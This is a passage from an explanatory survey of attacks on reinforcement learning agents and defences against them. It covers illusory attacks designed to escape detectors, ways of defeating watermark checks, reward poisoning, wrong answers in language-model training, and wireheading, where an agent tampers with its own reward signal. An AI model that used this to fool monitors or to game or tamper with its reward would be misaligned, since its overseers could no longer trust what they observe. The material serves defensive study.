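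Penalties on changed actions mainly address the network's oversensitivity. To address the lack of margin, Zhang and colleagues propose alternating training. The attacker first learns to beat the current agent, the agent then learns to cope with that attacker, and the two steps repeat. Memory also helps, because a fixed attacker makes the agent's problem partially observable. The researchers found that networks with memory could be more robust than those without it.

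Training against weaker attackers generally worked poorly. In experiments from 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, under attack at every step. It scored about 6 even without an attack, while an ordinary agent scored 3,168.

### The cost of robustness

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, measured how much training against the strongest attacker reduces ordinary performance. They compared standard and robust training on four simulated robots, and tested each agent without attack and under six kinds of attack.

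| Robot | No attack, standard training | No attack, robust training | Worst attack, standard training | Worst attack, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Robust training reduced the ordinary return by 32% to 72%. Judged by average return alone, it would be worthwhile only if attackers were present in a large share of runs, from about 44% for Ant to 74% for HalfCheetah. The case for it is stronger where one bad run does more harm than many good runs can offset, as with a vehicle or a chemical plant.

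Li and colleagues argue that this loss is usually avoidable, though the three-state game might suggest otherwise. They consider attackers who can show only observations that call for the same action as the true state. This excludes the game's attacker, who swaps states that need different actions. Earlier theoretical work had shown that, under this restriction, a single policy is best both with and without an attacker.

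On their account, the difficulty is finding that policy. Training improves a policy in small steps and stops where no small step helps. A very strong attacker creates many such stopping points, where the policy is robust but gets little reward. Li and colleagues propose adjusting the attacker's strength during training, and report better results than when they used the strongest attacker throughout.

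The 2020 penalty had seemed to reduce performance without attack only slightly, and the penalised humanoid even outperformed the ordinary one. The loss in performance therefore depends on the method and the task. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, though, because Li and colleagues tested their agents against learned attackers that did not exist in 2020.

### Plausible images with a different meaning

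Most of these defences assume that each pixel of a false observation stays close to its true value. The fake ball in Pong suggested that an attack could instead change what the image shows. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into an attack called SHIFT, which produces realistic images of a different situation, such as a road without the pedestrian who is actually crossing it.

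SHIFT uses a diffusion model, which generates a realistic image from random noise in many small steps. The model learns from ordinary runs to produce the next frame from the last few frames and actions. During an attack, SHIFT adjusts each step to favour frames that would make the victim choose a bad action for the true state. It also favours frames that a second network can reproduce accurately, because that network is trained only to reproduce normal frames and reproduces strange ones poorly.

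The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O starts from the true recent frames, so its images match the real scene apart from details such as a missing pedestrian. SHIFT-I starts from the false frames already shown and builds up an imaginary run, in which a car appears to have passed a crossing that it is still approaching. Between attack steps, the imaginary scene continues in line with the agent's actual actions, whereas Stuxnet's recorded loop could not respond to events. Illusory attacks, an earlier method, are designed to keep observations consistent in a similar way, but Sun and colleagues say that they do not scale to images.

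SHIFT was tested against five defences, including two that use their own diffusion models to reconstruct the true image. In Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, an ordinary agent scores 34.1 when it is not under attack. The results below are for DP-DQN, one of the diffusion-based defences.

| Attack on every step | Score | Steps on which the agent's action changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes of up to 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
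| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

In a driving simulator, SHIFT-I cut the agent's score to 6.2 or less whichever defence the agent used, compared with 40.3 for an ordinary agent that was not attacked. The paper's claim to break all known defences fits SHIFT-I better than SHIFT-O. In the shooting game Doom, an agent with one diffusion-based defence still scored 65.4 when SHIFT-O attacked only a quarter of the steps, compared with 75.4 for an ordinary agent that was not attacked.

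Both SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I can be detected. SHIFT-O makes an object vanish between frames, which breaks continuity, and a single true frame would expose SHIFT-I's imaginary scene. Sun and colleagues describe this as a trade-off among three goals: changing the meaning of the observation, fitting the earlier frames, and staying close to the true scene. Current attacks achieve at most two of them.

They also assume an attacker who knows the victim's policy and defences and sees the true state at every step. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on observations are impractical in many real applications because the attacker must be able to intercept and change the agent's inputs. The GPS and lidar experiments show that outsiders can alter some inputs from a distance, but neither involved rewriting a camera image frame by frame. SHIFT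 is therefore better evidence of the limits of current defences than of what attackers can do in practice.

### Random falsification during training

An attacker can also falsify observations while the agent is still learning how the world works. If the attacker follows a fixed rule, an agent that knows the rule can reverse the falsification. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) prevents this by making the rule random.

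Suppose a tank has two buttons, one that raises the water by 1 cm and one that lowers it by 1 cm, and a controller must learn which is which. Both arrangements are equally likely, and the starting level is equally likely to be above or below 50. The score depends only on the distance from 50. Before training, the attacker tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the attacker replaces every reading x with 100 − x throughout training, so a rising level looks like a falling one. The scores don't change, because levels of 40 and 60 are equally far from 50. Under either arrangement, the first button is equally likely to appear to raise or lower the water, so the controller can't learn from training which button is which. This is true even if the controller knows about the coin toss, unless it also knows the result.

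In the general version, X stands for the true rules by which actions change the state and Y for the rules that the agent observes. The attacker randomises Y so that it reveals as little as possible about X, within a budget for the cost of the changes. This is a problem from rate-distortion theory, which relates the amount of information that gets through to the error that results. Lu and colleagues prove that the agent's expected loss is at least

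ε × Pₑ

where Pₑ is the probability that even the best possible guess of X from Y is wrong. In this formula, ε is a loss that every policy other than the best one for the true rules exceeds. With the two buttons, Pₑ is one half. In a calculated example with three states and two equally likely sets of rules, the expected loss was about 44% of the value that the agent could have achieved without the attack.

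"Provably invincible" means that no analysis of the falsified training data can avoid this loss, even if the agent knows the attacker's probabilities. The proof assumes that the true rules come from a finite list with known probabilities and stay the same in training and in use. It also assumes that each set of rules has a different best policy, and that the agent fixes its policy using Y alone. If the tank controller could press a button once in operation and receive an accurate reading, it would immediately know the arrangement.

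Rewards can also reveal the true state. In one of the paper's experiments, the attacker randomly swaps the labels of three states but leaves the rewards unchanged. The rewards are between 1 and 1.3 in the first state, between 2 and 2.3 in the second, and between 3 and 3.3 in the third. An agent that knew these ranges beforehand and received the true rewards could work out the swap.

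## When a falsified world can be detected and when it cannot

An agent that notices a falsification can stop, call an operator or switch to another sensor. Whether it can notice depends on how much the sequence of falsified observations differs from the sequence it would normally receive.

### Two explanations for one record

A detector uses the record of what the agent observed and did to decide whether the observations are genuine or someone is falsifying them. It can raise a false alarm in a normal run or miss an attack, and tuning it to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other.

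For a given false-alarm rate, the rule that misses the fewest attacks is to calculate how probable the record would be with and without an attack, and to raise an alarm when it is sufficiently more probable with one. This result is called the Neyman-Pearson theorem.

Franzmeyer and colleagues use a one-step game as an example. The game starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. The agent sees the state and picks one of two actions. Suppose each state has one correct action, which earns 1, and the other action earns 0. Without an attack, the agent always earns 1. An attacker who always displays the wrong state cuts this to 0, but the agent then sees state 1 in two thirds of its games instead of one third.

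State 1 is therefore twice as likely under attack as in normal play, so each sighting of it doubles the odds that the agent is under attack, while each sighting of state 2 halves them. In 30 attacked games, the agent would typically see state 1 about 20 times and state 2 about 10 times. The ten extra doublings multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. An agent that initially thought an attack was a thousand times less likely than normal play would now consider the two about equally likely.

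The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how fast such evidence builds up on average. If P₀(τ) is the probability of a record τ in normal operation and P₁(τ) is its probability under attack, the divergence is

D(P₀ ‖ P₁) = Σ P₀(τ) log₂ [P₀(τ) / P₁(τ)]

where the sum covers all possible records. With logarithms to base 2, it gives the average number of doublings that a normal record contributes in favour of the correct hypothesis. For one game against the attacker who always lies,

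D = (1/3) log₂(1/2) + (2/3) log₂ 2 = −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3

so 30 games contribute ten doublings. The order of the two distributions usually matters, but in this game both orders give 1/3, and evidence of an attack builds up at the same rate.

The divergence also limits what any detector can achieve. If α is the false-alarm rate and β is the share of attacks that the detector misses, then

α log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ D(P₀ ‖ P₁)

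If D is 0.01 for a whole record and the detector raises a false alarm on 3% of normal records, it can catch at most about 5.5% of attacks.

When D is zero, every record is exactly as probable under attack as in normal operation. By the inequality, α must then equal 1 − β, so the alarm sounds equally often with and without an attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues write that both error rates are then one half, but other values are possible, since a detector that never sounds has no false alarms and misses every attack. In every case the alarm carries no information, and collecting more records does not help.

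### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues design attacks around this limit. An ε-illusory attack is the falsification rule ν that minimises the victim's expected reward, subject to

D(P₀ ‖ P_ν) ≤ ε

where P_ν is the distribution of the victim's records under the attack. Unlike a perturbation budget, this constraint limits how unusual the whole record may look, so an observation can be completely wrong if it fits what came before. To keep the sequence consistent, the attacker uses both the true state and everything the victim has observed and done.

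With ε = 0, the attack is a perfect illusory attack. In the one-step game, the attacker always displays state 2 when the true state is 1, and displays state 1 half the time when the true state is 2. The agent then sees state 1 in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of games, the same fraction as without an attack.

| Attacker | How often the agent sees state 1 | Agent's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1 |
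| Always displays the wrong state | 2/3 | 0 |
| Perfect illusory attack | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The agent is right only when the true state is 2 and the display is accurate, which also happens in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of games. Franzmeyer and colleagues report 1/6 for this case and the same 1 and 0 for the other two. A reward of 1 for every correct action cannot produce 1/6, but a reward of 2 for the correct action in state 1 and 1/2 in state 2 would produce all three values. With either set of rewards, the attacker does less damage by staying hidden than it could have done otherwise.

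As in the three-state game, an agent can limit its losses by ignoring what it is shown. With the rewards in the table, an agent that always acts as if the state were 2 earns 2/3 whether or not anyone is attacking, but it gives up a third of the reward it could earn in normal operation.

In longer tasks, a perfect illusory attack begins with a false starting observation. The attacker then simulates the world from that starting point, feeds the victim's real actions into the simulation and shows the victim the results.

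Suppose the water level in the tank is equally likely to start at 45 cm or 55 cm. When it starts at 55 cm, the attacker displays 45 cm. The controller adds 5 cm, and the simulation displays a successful correction to 50 cm, but the real level is now 60 cm, 2 cm above the rim. When the level starts at 45 cm, the attacker displays 55 cm, and the controller leaves the tank too low. Half of the displayed runs still start at 45 cm and half at 55 cm, as normal, and each continues exactly as a working gauge would show.

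This attack works only if the false starting points are as common as the true ones. The attacker must also see every action and be able to simulate the plant accurately, including its random variation.

### Tests on four simulated tasks

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested both perfect attacks and attacks that an attacker agent learned by trial and error. Training penalizes the attacker for exceeding the limit on divergence. The penalty grows while the attacker is over the limit and shrinks while it is under.

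Calculating the divergence exactly is feasible only for very short tasks, because each false observation can depend on the entire history. *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Jain, 2024) extended the exact method from one time step to two. For long tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues instead used the distance between each false observation and the one that a simulator predicted from the previous false observation and the victim's action.

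The victims had a detector that learned how observations normally follow from actions and scored each new observation by how poorly it fit. The detector's scores were added up over each episode, and an alarm sounded if the total passed a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the alarm sounded in 3% of normal episodes. The table gives the victim's reward, with the share of episodes that set off the alarm in brackets.

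| Task | No attack | Attack trained only for damage | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |

The detector caught nearly all the attacks that were not designed to avoid detection. It flagged perfect attacks about as often as normal episodes, as the theory predicts. But perfect attacks were not always very harmful. In Hopper, the victim still earned about 70% of its normal reward.

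The learned illusory attacks did less damage than the unconstrained ones but usually escaped detection. In HalfCheetah, the detector raised no alarms during these attacks, although it raised false alarms in 3.1% of normal episodes. The false observations probably fitted the detector's predictions better than real ones did. A detector could in principle look for readings that fit too well, but at these rates it would need nearly 100 episodes without an alarm before their absence became suspicious.

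The attacker had two advantages in this experiment. It had access to the simulator that generated the victim's world, and Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted ε on each task to the sensitivity of their detector. The results for learned attacks therefore show that an attacker can evade a detector it has been tuned against, but are weaker evidence that it can evade an unfamiliar one.

The experiment may overstate how useful detection is. When comparing attacks, the researchers counted an attack as harmless in every episode where the alarm sounded. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the unconstrained attack ended the episode after about nine steps, which leaves little time to respond to an alarm.

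The same paper tested robust policies as an alternative to detection. Randomised smoothing improved the victims' performance by 61% on average against attacks with a budget of 0.05, but by only 15% against attacks with a budget of 0.2. Training against a learned attacker improved it by 10% and 8% respectively. (The paper gives the smaller budget as 0.02 in one sentence, but the appendix has 0.05 throughout.) Smoothing can therefore handle small changes, and detectors can catch large ones that break the normal sequence of events, but illusory attacks make large changes that fit the sequence.

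Franzmeyer and colleagues also asked ten graduate students to judge short videos of CartPole and Pendulum. After watching a normal example, the students said whether each video showed the same system. They called 34.2% of normal videos suspicious, compared with 32.4% of those with learned illusory attacks, and 81.4% and 83.3% of those with the two kinds of ordinary attack.

The students could clearly recognise an ordinary attack, but the study is too small to show that illusory attacks are as hard to recognise as the averages suggest. The CartPole clips lasted only ten frames, and the students had no experience with the systems. An operator who has watched one plant for years and can inspect it in person has a much better chance of recognising an attack.

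### Newer detectors

*Illusory Attacks* calls for better detectors. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares several on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, under nine kinds of disturbance. One of these replaces current observations with earlier ones and leaves the record of actions intact, much like a replay. A detector of the same family as the one above had the highest average score, 0.874, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The lowest score was 0.539. The disturbances don't adapt to the detector, so these scores don't show how well the detectors would detect an attacker who does.

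The 2025 survey by Wu and colleagues includes a detector that checks for breaks in the motion between video frames and another, the Action Distribution Divergence Detector, that monitors the agent's actions. Monitoring actions does not help against a perfect illusory attack. The victim chooses its actions based on observations with normal statistics, so its actions have normal statistics too.

Attackers have also become better at evading detection. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its attack can evade two detectors in three Atari games. The test checked whether 1,000 altered states from each attack looked natural, which is narrower than checking whether a whole sequence makes sense.

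*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the time an attacker needs to learn how the world works well enough to imitate it undetected with the time the agent needs to learn enough to notice a poor imitation. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, its method can reliably detect even intermittent attacks.

None of these methods can detect a falsified world when the divergence is zero. In that case, the agent must either obtain evidence that the attacker does not control or act in a way that the attacker cannot follow.

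### Secret variations in the commands

Replay attacks are a simpler problem, but ordinary detectors often miss them too. A controller typically predicts each reading from its earlier readings and commands, and raises an alarm if the prediction is too far off. When a replay begins, the recorded readings may disagree with the predictions. In many systems, the disagreement fades as the controller updates its estimate to fit the recording. The detection rate then falls to the false-alarm rate, as Liu, Mo and Johansson explain in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*. In other systems, the disagreement grows until the alarm sounds.

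For the first kind of system, Mo and Sinopoli proposed physical watermarking, the defence that relies on secret variations in the control signal.

Suppose 5 cm of water drains from the tank at every step. The controller reads 45, pours in 5 cm, and reads 45 again. An attacker can easily record these readings and loop them. Now suppose the controller secretly tosses a coin before each pour, and pours 6 cm for heads or 4 cm for tails. The next genuine reading is 46 after heads and 44 after tails. A recording reflects old tosses, which match the new ones only half the time, so the chance of ten matches in a row is 1 in 1,024.

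Real plants have random disturbances of their own, so the check has to be statistical. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, begin with a plant whose state x changes according to

x′ = ax + b(g + e) + w

Here g is the command that the policy calls for, e is the secret variation and w is the plant's own random disturbance. The numbers a and b describe how the plant responds to its previous state and to commands. From the readings z, the controller calculates

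r = z′ − az − bg − be

If the readings are genuine, r equals w. The first test checks that the average of r² equals the normal variance of w. The second adds the watermark back and checks that the average of (r + be)² equals the variance of w plus the variance of be.

With both variances set to 1, the tests should give 1 and 2. The calculation below assumes a policy that depends only on the current reading.

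| Source of the readings | First test (should be 1) | Second test (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound sensor | 1 | 2 |
| Replay | 3 | 2 |
| Simulation with no random disturbance and no watermark | 1 | 0 |
| Simulation with a normal disturbance but no watermark | 2 | 1 |
| Simulation with a normal disturbance and the actual watermark | 1 | 2 |

A replay fails the first test because it contains the old watermark and lacks the current one. The controller needs both tests because unnaturally smooth readings (third row) lack both the disturbance and the watermark, and with these variances the two omissions cancel out in the first test.

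The fourth row shows why the variation must be random as well as secret. Without intercepting anything, an attacker who knows the policy can use the readings it supplied to work out the ordinary command g, but not the random variation e. It can then simulate the plant's response to g.

Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if false readings pass both tests indefinitely, the average squared distortion they add to the plant's disturbance is zero. This holds even if the attacker controls every sensor and coordinates them. If the plant is also stable, so that past errors fade on their own, the readings must match the true state on average, and the plant must perform as well as it appears to. The proof assumes that the plant is linear, that the controller has an exact model of it, and that the mechanism carrying out the commands can be trusted. In practice the controller has to decide after a limited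 time, so there will be some false alarms and some delay.

The stability condition matters for the tank because water that enters stays there until something removes it, so a false reading can create an error that never fades. If a gauge always reads 5 cm low, its readings still settle at 46 after heads and 44 after tails, while the real level is 5 cm higher. The watermark shows that the gauge is responding to current commands, but not that its zero point is correct. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues likewise point out in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that watermarking can fail when an attacker who knows the plant adds errors that do not depend on the commands.

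Watermarking also makes control less precise. In the tank, the level varies by a centimetre solely for detection. Larger variations expose a replay sooner but disturb the plant more. Liu, Mo and Johansson describe designs that choose the watermark to maximise the divergence between normal and replayed readings, within a limit on the loss of control performance. An illusory attacker tries to keep this divergence small.

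Weerakkody and colleagues simulated this trade-off with four connected tanks and two pumps. They considered watermarks that raised a combined penalty for control errors and effort by 10% to 100%. Their example of a replay with watermarking used a false-alarm rate of 5% and a 30% increase in the penalty, which is substantial for a plant that may never face a replay.

According to POWER's *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, researchers have tested the method on systems that balance electricity generation and on equipment that connects small generators to the grid. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) extends it to controllers that use cameras. An explicit formula for every pixel would be impractical, so this version converts images into a learned summary and checks whether the summary changes as expected from the controller's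 commands. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) studies how added noise affects controllers that give extra weight to bad outcomes.

### Attackers who can read the commands

The last row of the table describes an attacker who can read the whole command, including its secret part. The attacker feeds this command into a simulation, adds a disturbance of normal strength and passes both tests. In the tank example, the attacker sees a pour of 6 cm where the rule called for 5, and displays 46. The proof assumes that a false sensor cannot separate the watermark from the plant's own disturbance, so it does not cover this attacker.

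Watermarking therefore fails against an attacker who sees the commands and can simulate the plant accurately. This attacker is carrying out a perfect illusory attack, in which the simulation responds to the watermark as it would to any other action.

Published guarantees of detection depend on keeping at least part of the command secret. *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Physical Watermarking* (2021) assumes that the attacker may know the plant's equations and the control policy but cannot read the control signal. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) proposes a watermark for a harder case, in which the attacker can read some of the commands and uses them to construct false readings.

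A watermark can plausibly stay secret from an attacker who has compromised only a sensor, but this is much less plausible if the attacker has compromised the controller. A check running outside the compromised controller could have used a watermark to detect Stuxnet's looped recording, but the code that intercepted the commands to the valves could also have read the watermark and simulated a response.

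The attacker also needs an accurate model of the plant. In *Learning-based attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2018), the attacker can read every sensor and control signal but does not know how the plant behaves. It first learns this by watching without interfering, then feeds the controller simulated sensor readings while sending its own commands to the real plant. The defence adds noise to make the plant harder to learn. Unlike a watermark, this noise can help even if the attacker sees it, but only while the attacker's model is still poor.

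Weerakkody and colleagues instead make part of the plant unpredictable. Their moving-target defence connects extra components, with their own sensors, to the original plant. How these components respond changes at every step on a schedule only the defender knows, so even an attacker who reads every signal cannot calculate what the extra sensors should show.

A simulation tested this on the four tanks, with four extra state variables and two extra sensors. The attacker increased the voltage to the pumps and tried to subtract the effect from the sensor readings. The attacker was easily detected without the schedule, but when given the schedule it changed the water levels significantly and remained hidden.

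## Corrupted reward signals

An agent that knows the state perfectly can still learn a harmful policy if its reward is false. A fault or an attacker can falsify the reward, and some agents have reason to falsify it themselves.

### The corrupted-reward model

In 2017, Everitt and colleagues added one element to the ordinary decision process, a corruption function C that turns the true reward in each state into the observed reward:

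observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (Everitt et al., 2017) defines a corrupt reward Markov decision process, in which a function C converts the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged elsewhere. The model assumes that the robot always knows which state it is in and that C never changes.

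The researchers measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than a policy that knew the true rewards from the start. Their first result, a no-free-lunch theorem, is that no policy does well if the true rewards and the corruption could be anything. Every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image. Suppose a controller can hold the tank at 50 cm or 60 cm.

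| | Accurate reward signal | Reversed reward signal |
|---|---|---|
| True reward at 50 cm | 1 | 0 |
| True reward at 60 cm | 0 | 1 |
| Observed reward at 50 cm | 1 | 1 |
| Observed reward at 60 cm | 0 | 0 |

The controller observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds always add up to 1 per step, so no policy can guarantee more than half. For example, a controller that always holds 50 cm receives the full reward in one world and none in the other, while one that divides its time equally receives half in each.

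The theorem makes the very pessimistic assumption that an observed reward could correspond to any true reward, in which case it carries no information. Everitt and colleagues therefore tried an easier setting, in which at most q states have false rewards, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and states with high true rewards are common.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" considers two agents that learn from experience by updating probabilities. One maximises the observed reward. The other treats the observed reward only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects. In the worst case, both miss nearly all the true reward they could have earned. With 20 states whose rewards might be false, this shortfall, called regret, can average 0.95 per step out of a maximum of 1.

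The first agent fails because it heads for the false reward. The second explores and then settles on the state that looks best given its assumptions, but it fails because it does not know which rewards are false. If just two are false, the state it chose could be the worst and the state with the lowest observed reward could be the best, and nothing the agent can observe would rule this out.

### Checking a reward from somewhere else

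In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in that state. If a robot's reward sensor fails in the shower and gives a false reward there, the robot cannot check that reward from any other state. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can also learn about the rewards of other states. For example, the robot could stand in the kitchen and ask a person whether showering is useful.

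Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that its feedback is false in at most one of them. Under ordinary feedback, it observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could then be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. With decoupled feedback, the agent receives feedback about both states while in each one. If the feedback in both states gives 0 for the first and 1 for the second, those values must be right, since otherwise the feedback would be false in both states.

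If at most q locations give false reports about each state, the agent can learn all the true rewards when it can check each state either from a location known to be safe or from more than 2q locations. In the second case, most of the reports are true, so the agent can rely on the majority. Its average regret then falls to zero over time.

This result favours some ways of teaching an agent over others. A supervisor can evaluate any situation while the agent is in a laboratory with reliable equipment. An agent that learns values from stories can hear about a state from many places. But an agent that infers a person's goals by watching them learns mainly about states close to its current one, so it may not have enough independent checks.

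Decoupling helps when the error depends on where the agent is, as with a wet sensor, but not when it depends on what the agent is asking about. A supervisor who wrongly believes that 60 cm is a safe level will give the same answer wherever the agent is. Decoupling also doesn't help when someone falsifies every source consistently, just as three gauges that all read 5 cm high still agree with each other.

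### Choosing at random among good options

An agent that can't independently check its rewards can reduce its risk by not seeking the highest one. Everitt and colleagues studied quantilisation, an idea from Jessica Taylor. A quantilising agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

Suppose there are N states, at most q of them with false rewards. The guarantee assumes that good states are common enough for at least (1 − δ)N of them to be on the list. In the worst case, all q false states are on it too and are worth nothing. The agent's average true reward is then at least

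δ × [1 − q / ((1 − δ)N)]

A higher threshold selects better states but leaves fewer to choose from, so the agent is more likely to pick a false one. With q false states among N, the best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which guarantees an average reward of at least (1 − √(q/N))². With one false state in 1,000, the threshold is about 0.97, the agent chooses among at least 31 states, and its average reward is at least 0.94. With 100 false states in 1,000, the guaranteed average falls to 0.47.

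Random choice helps because an agent that seeks the highest reward is drawn to the states where an error has inflated the reward. If false rewards occurred in random places, random choice would make no difference. In the boat-racing game, circling in the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent willing to give up a fifth of its score could have chosen among many winning strategies.

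Everitt and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid. One tile, the false tile, had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one to four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles worth 0.1. Two of the agents used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. One usually took the action with the highest estimate. The other, the softmax version, chose actions at random but gave higher probabilities to those with higher estimates. The table shows average true rewards over 100 runs of a million steps. Its last column shows the average that would result from choosing evenly between the goal tiles and the false tile.

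| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The observed rewards do not reveal these differences. Q-learning's observed reward was about 0.92 in every case, and those of the quantilising agents were between 0.84 and 0.98. The softmax results show that randomness alone is not enough. Softmax randomises over actions, and many actions can lead to the same false reward.

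With two or four goal tiles, the quantilising agents did about as well as they would by choosing evenly among the selected tiles. With only one goal tile, two of the three agents did much worse, although all three thresholds select the same tiles. Those two agents must have ended up on the false tile far more than half the time, which the definition of quantilisation does not explain. The results are also averages over runs that varied widely, because an agent that picks the false tile stays there and earns nothing.

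In most tasks, an agent cannot collect reward by staying in one place. It has to choose among whole policies and make sure that they do not all collect their reward from the same false state. Everitt and colleagues define such an agent but describe it as impractical, because it would have to estimate the value of every fixed policy.

### Reward poisoning

In reward poisoning, an attacker falsifies rewards during training so that the agent learns a policy the attacker wants. The attacker may need to change very little. Suppose a controller earns 1 for holding a tank at 50 cm and 0 for holding it at 60 cm, which causes a flood. Raising the second reward to 1.1 is enough to make the controller learn to flood the tank, even if all other rewards and gauge readings stay accurate.

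In the grid experiment, one false reward among 25 tiles, only 0.1 higher than the reward on the goal tiles, cut the true reward of ordinary Q-learning to between 1% and 3% of the reward on a goal tile. The experiment treats the false reward as an error rather than an attack, but a saboteur who falsified the reward on that tile would get the same result. To defeat a quantilising agent, an attacker would have to falsify many more tiles, so that most of the states on the agent's list had false rewards.

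### Language models trained on wrong answers

Developers often train language models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, and a program rewards it if its final answer matches a stored one. When the stored answer is wrong, the model gets no reward for a correct answer and may get a full reward for giving the same wrong answer.

Random errors in the checking are less harmful than they might seem. Suppose the program rejects a share a of correct answers and accepts a share b of wrong ones. On average, a correct answer then earns 1 − a and a wrong one earns b, so the advantage of being right shrinks from 1 to

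1 − a − b

When a is 20% and b is 10%, the advantage is 0.7, and training still pushes the model towards correct answers, though more slowly. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with the prediction that this kind of noise can mainly affect the speed of learning. It also warns that when a second language model checks the answers, its errors depend on factors like the order of the answers and the wording of the prompt, so a model in training could learn to exploit them.

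A wrong stored answer is a more serious fault because it reverses the reward for that problem every time the model attempts it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested this by replacing a share of the correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. This is a demanding test because it rewards the model's most likely mistake. Across seven combinations of model and subject, performance on new problems mostly stayed close to normal when up to 30% of the stored answers were wrong. The Qwen models tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, but performance declined at 50% for Llama and for Qwen on graph problems.

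Llama's training on mathematics shows why observed reward is a poor guide to these losses. Its reward rose almost identically whatever the share of wrong answers in its training data, because it learned the wrong answers nearly as quickly as the right ones. The paper concludes that such rapid gains came from memorising answers, and that models improving quickly on clean data were generally less robust to false data.

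*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds that accuracy falls steadily as the share of wrong answers in the training data rises, with a measurable loss at 20–30% and no safe level. The models' reasoning also became shorter, dropping on a difficult mathematics benchmark from an average of 1,343 tokens (units of text) with clean data to 932 when every stored answer was wrong. Existing changes to the training algorithm did not solve the problem.

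The two papers disagree less at low levels of error than their conclusions suggest, since a small but measurable loss can also count as near-normal performance. They conflict mainly at high levels, where the result appears to depend heavily on the model. A 2025 study reported that Qwen models could learn mathematics even from incorrect rewards, but Zhu and Kang argued in a 2026 rebuttal that noise does harm performance. Results for Qwen are therefore a weak basis for assuming that other models will tolerate false rewards. None of these experiments involved an attacker who chose which answers to falsify, and well-chosen falsifications could do more damage than the same number of errors elsewhere.

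### The delusion box

An agent that can alter its own reward signal may have reason to do so. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats neglected to eat so they could activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, as with the circling boat, the score measures what it was designed to measure but captures the designers' goal poorly. In wireheading, the agent interferes with the measurement. A better-designed score can prevent ordinary reward hacking, but preventing wireheading requires a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal.

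*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes the problem in general terms. It places a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and also gives the box a program, which can rewrite the next observation in any way. Initially, the box passes observations through unchanged. The box represents any means by which an agent could control its own inputs, such as a GPS bug that let a self-driving car appear to be at its destination.

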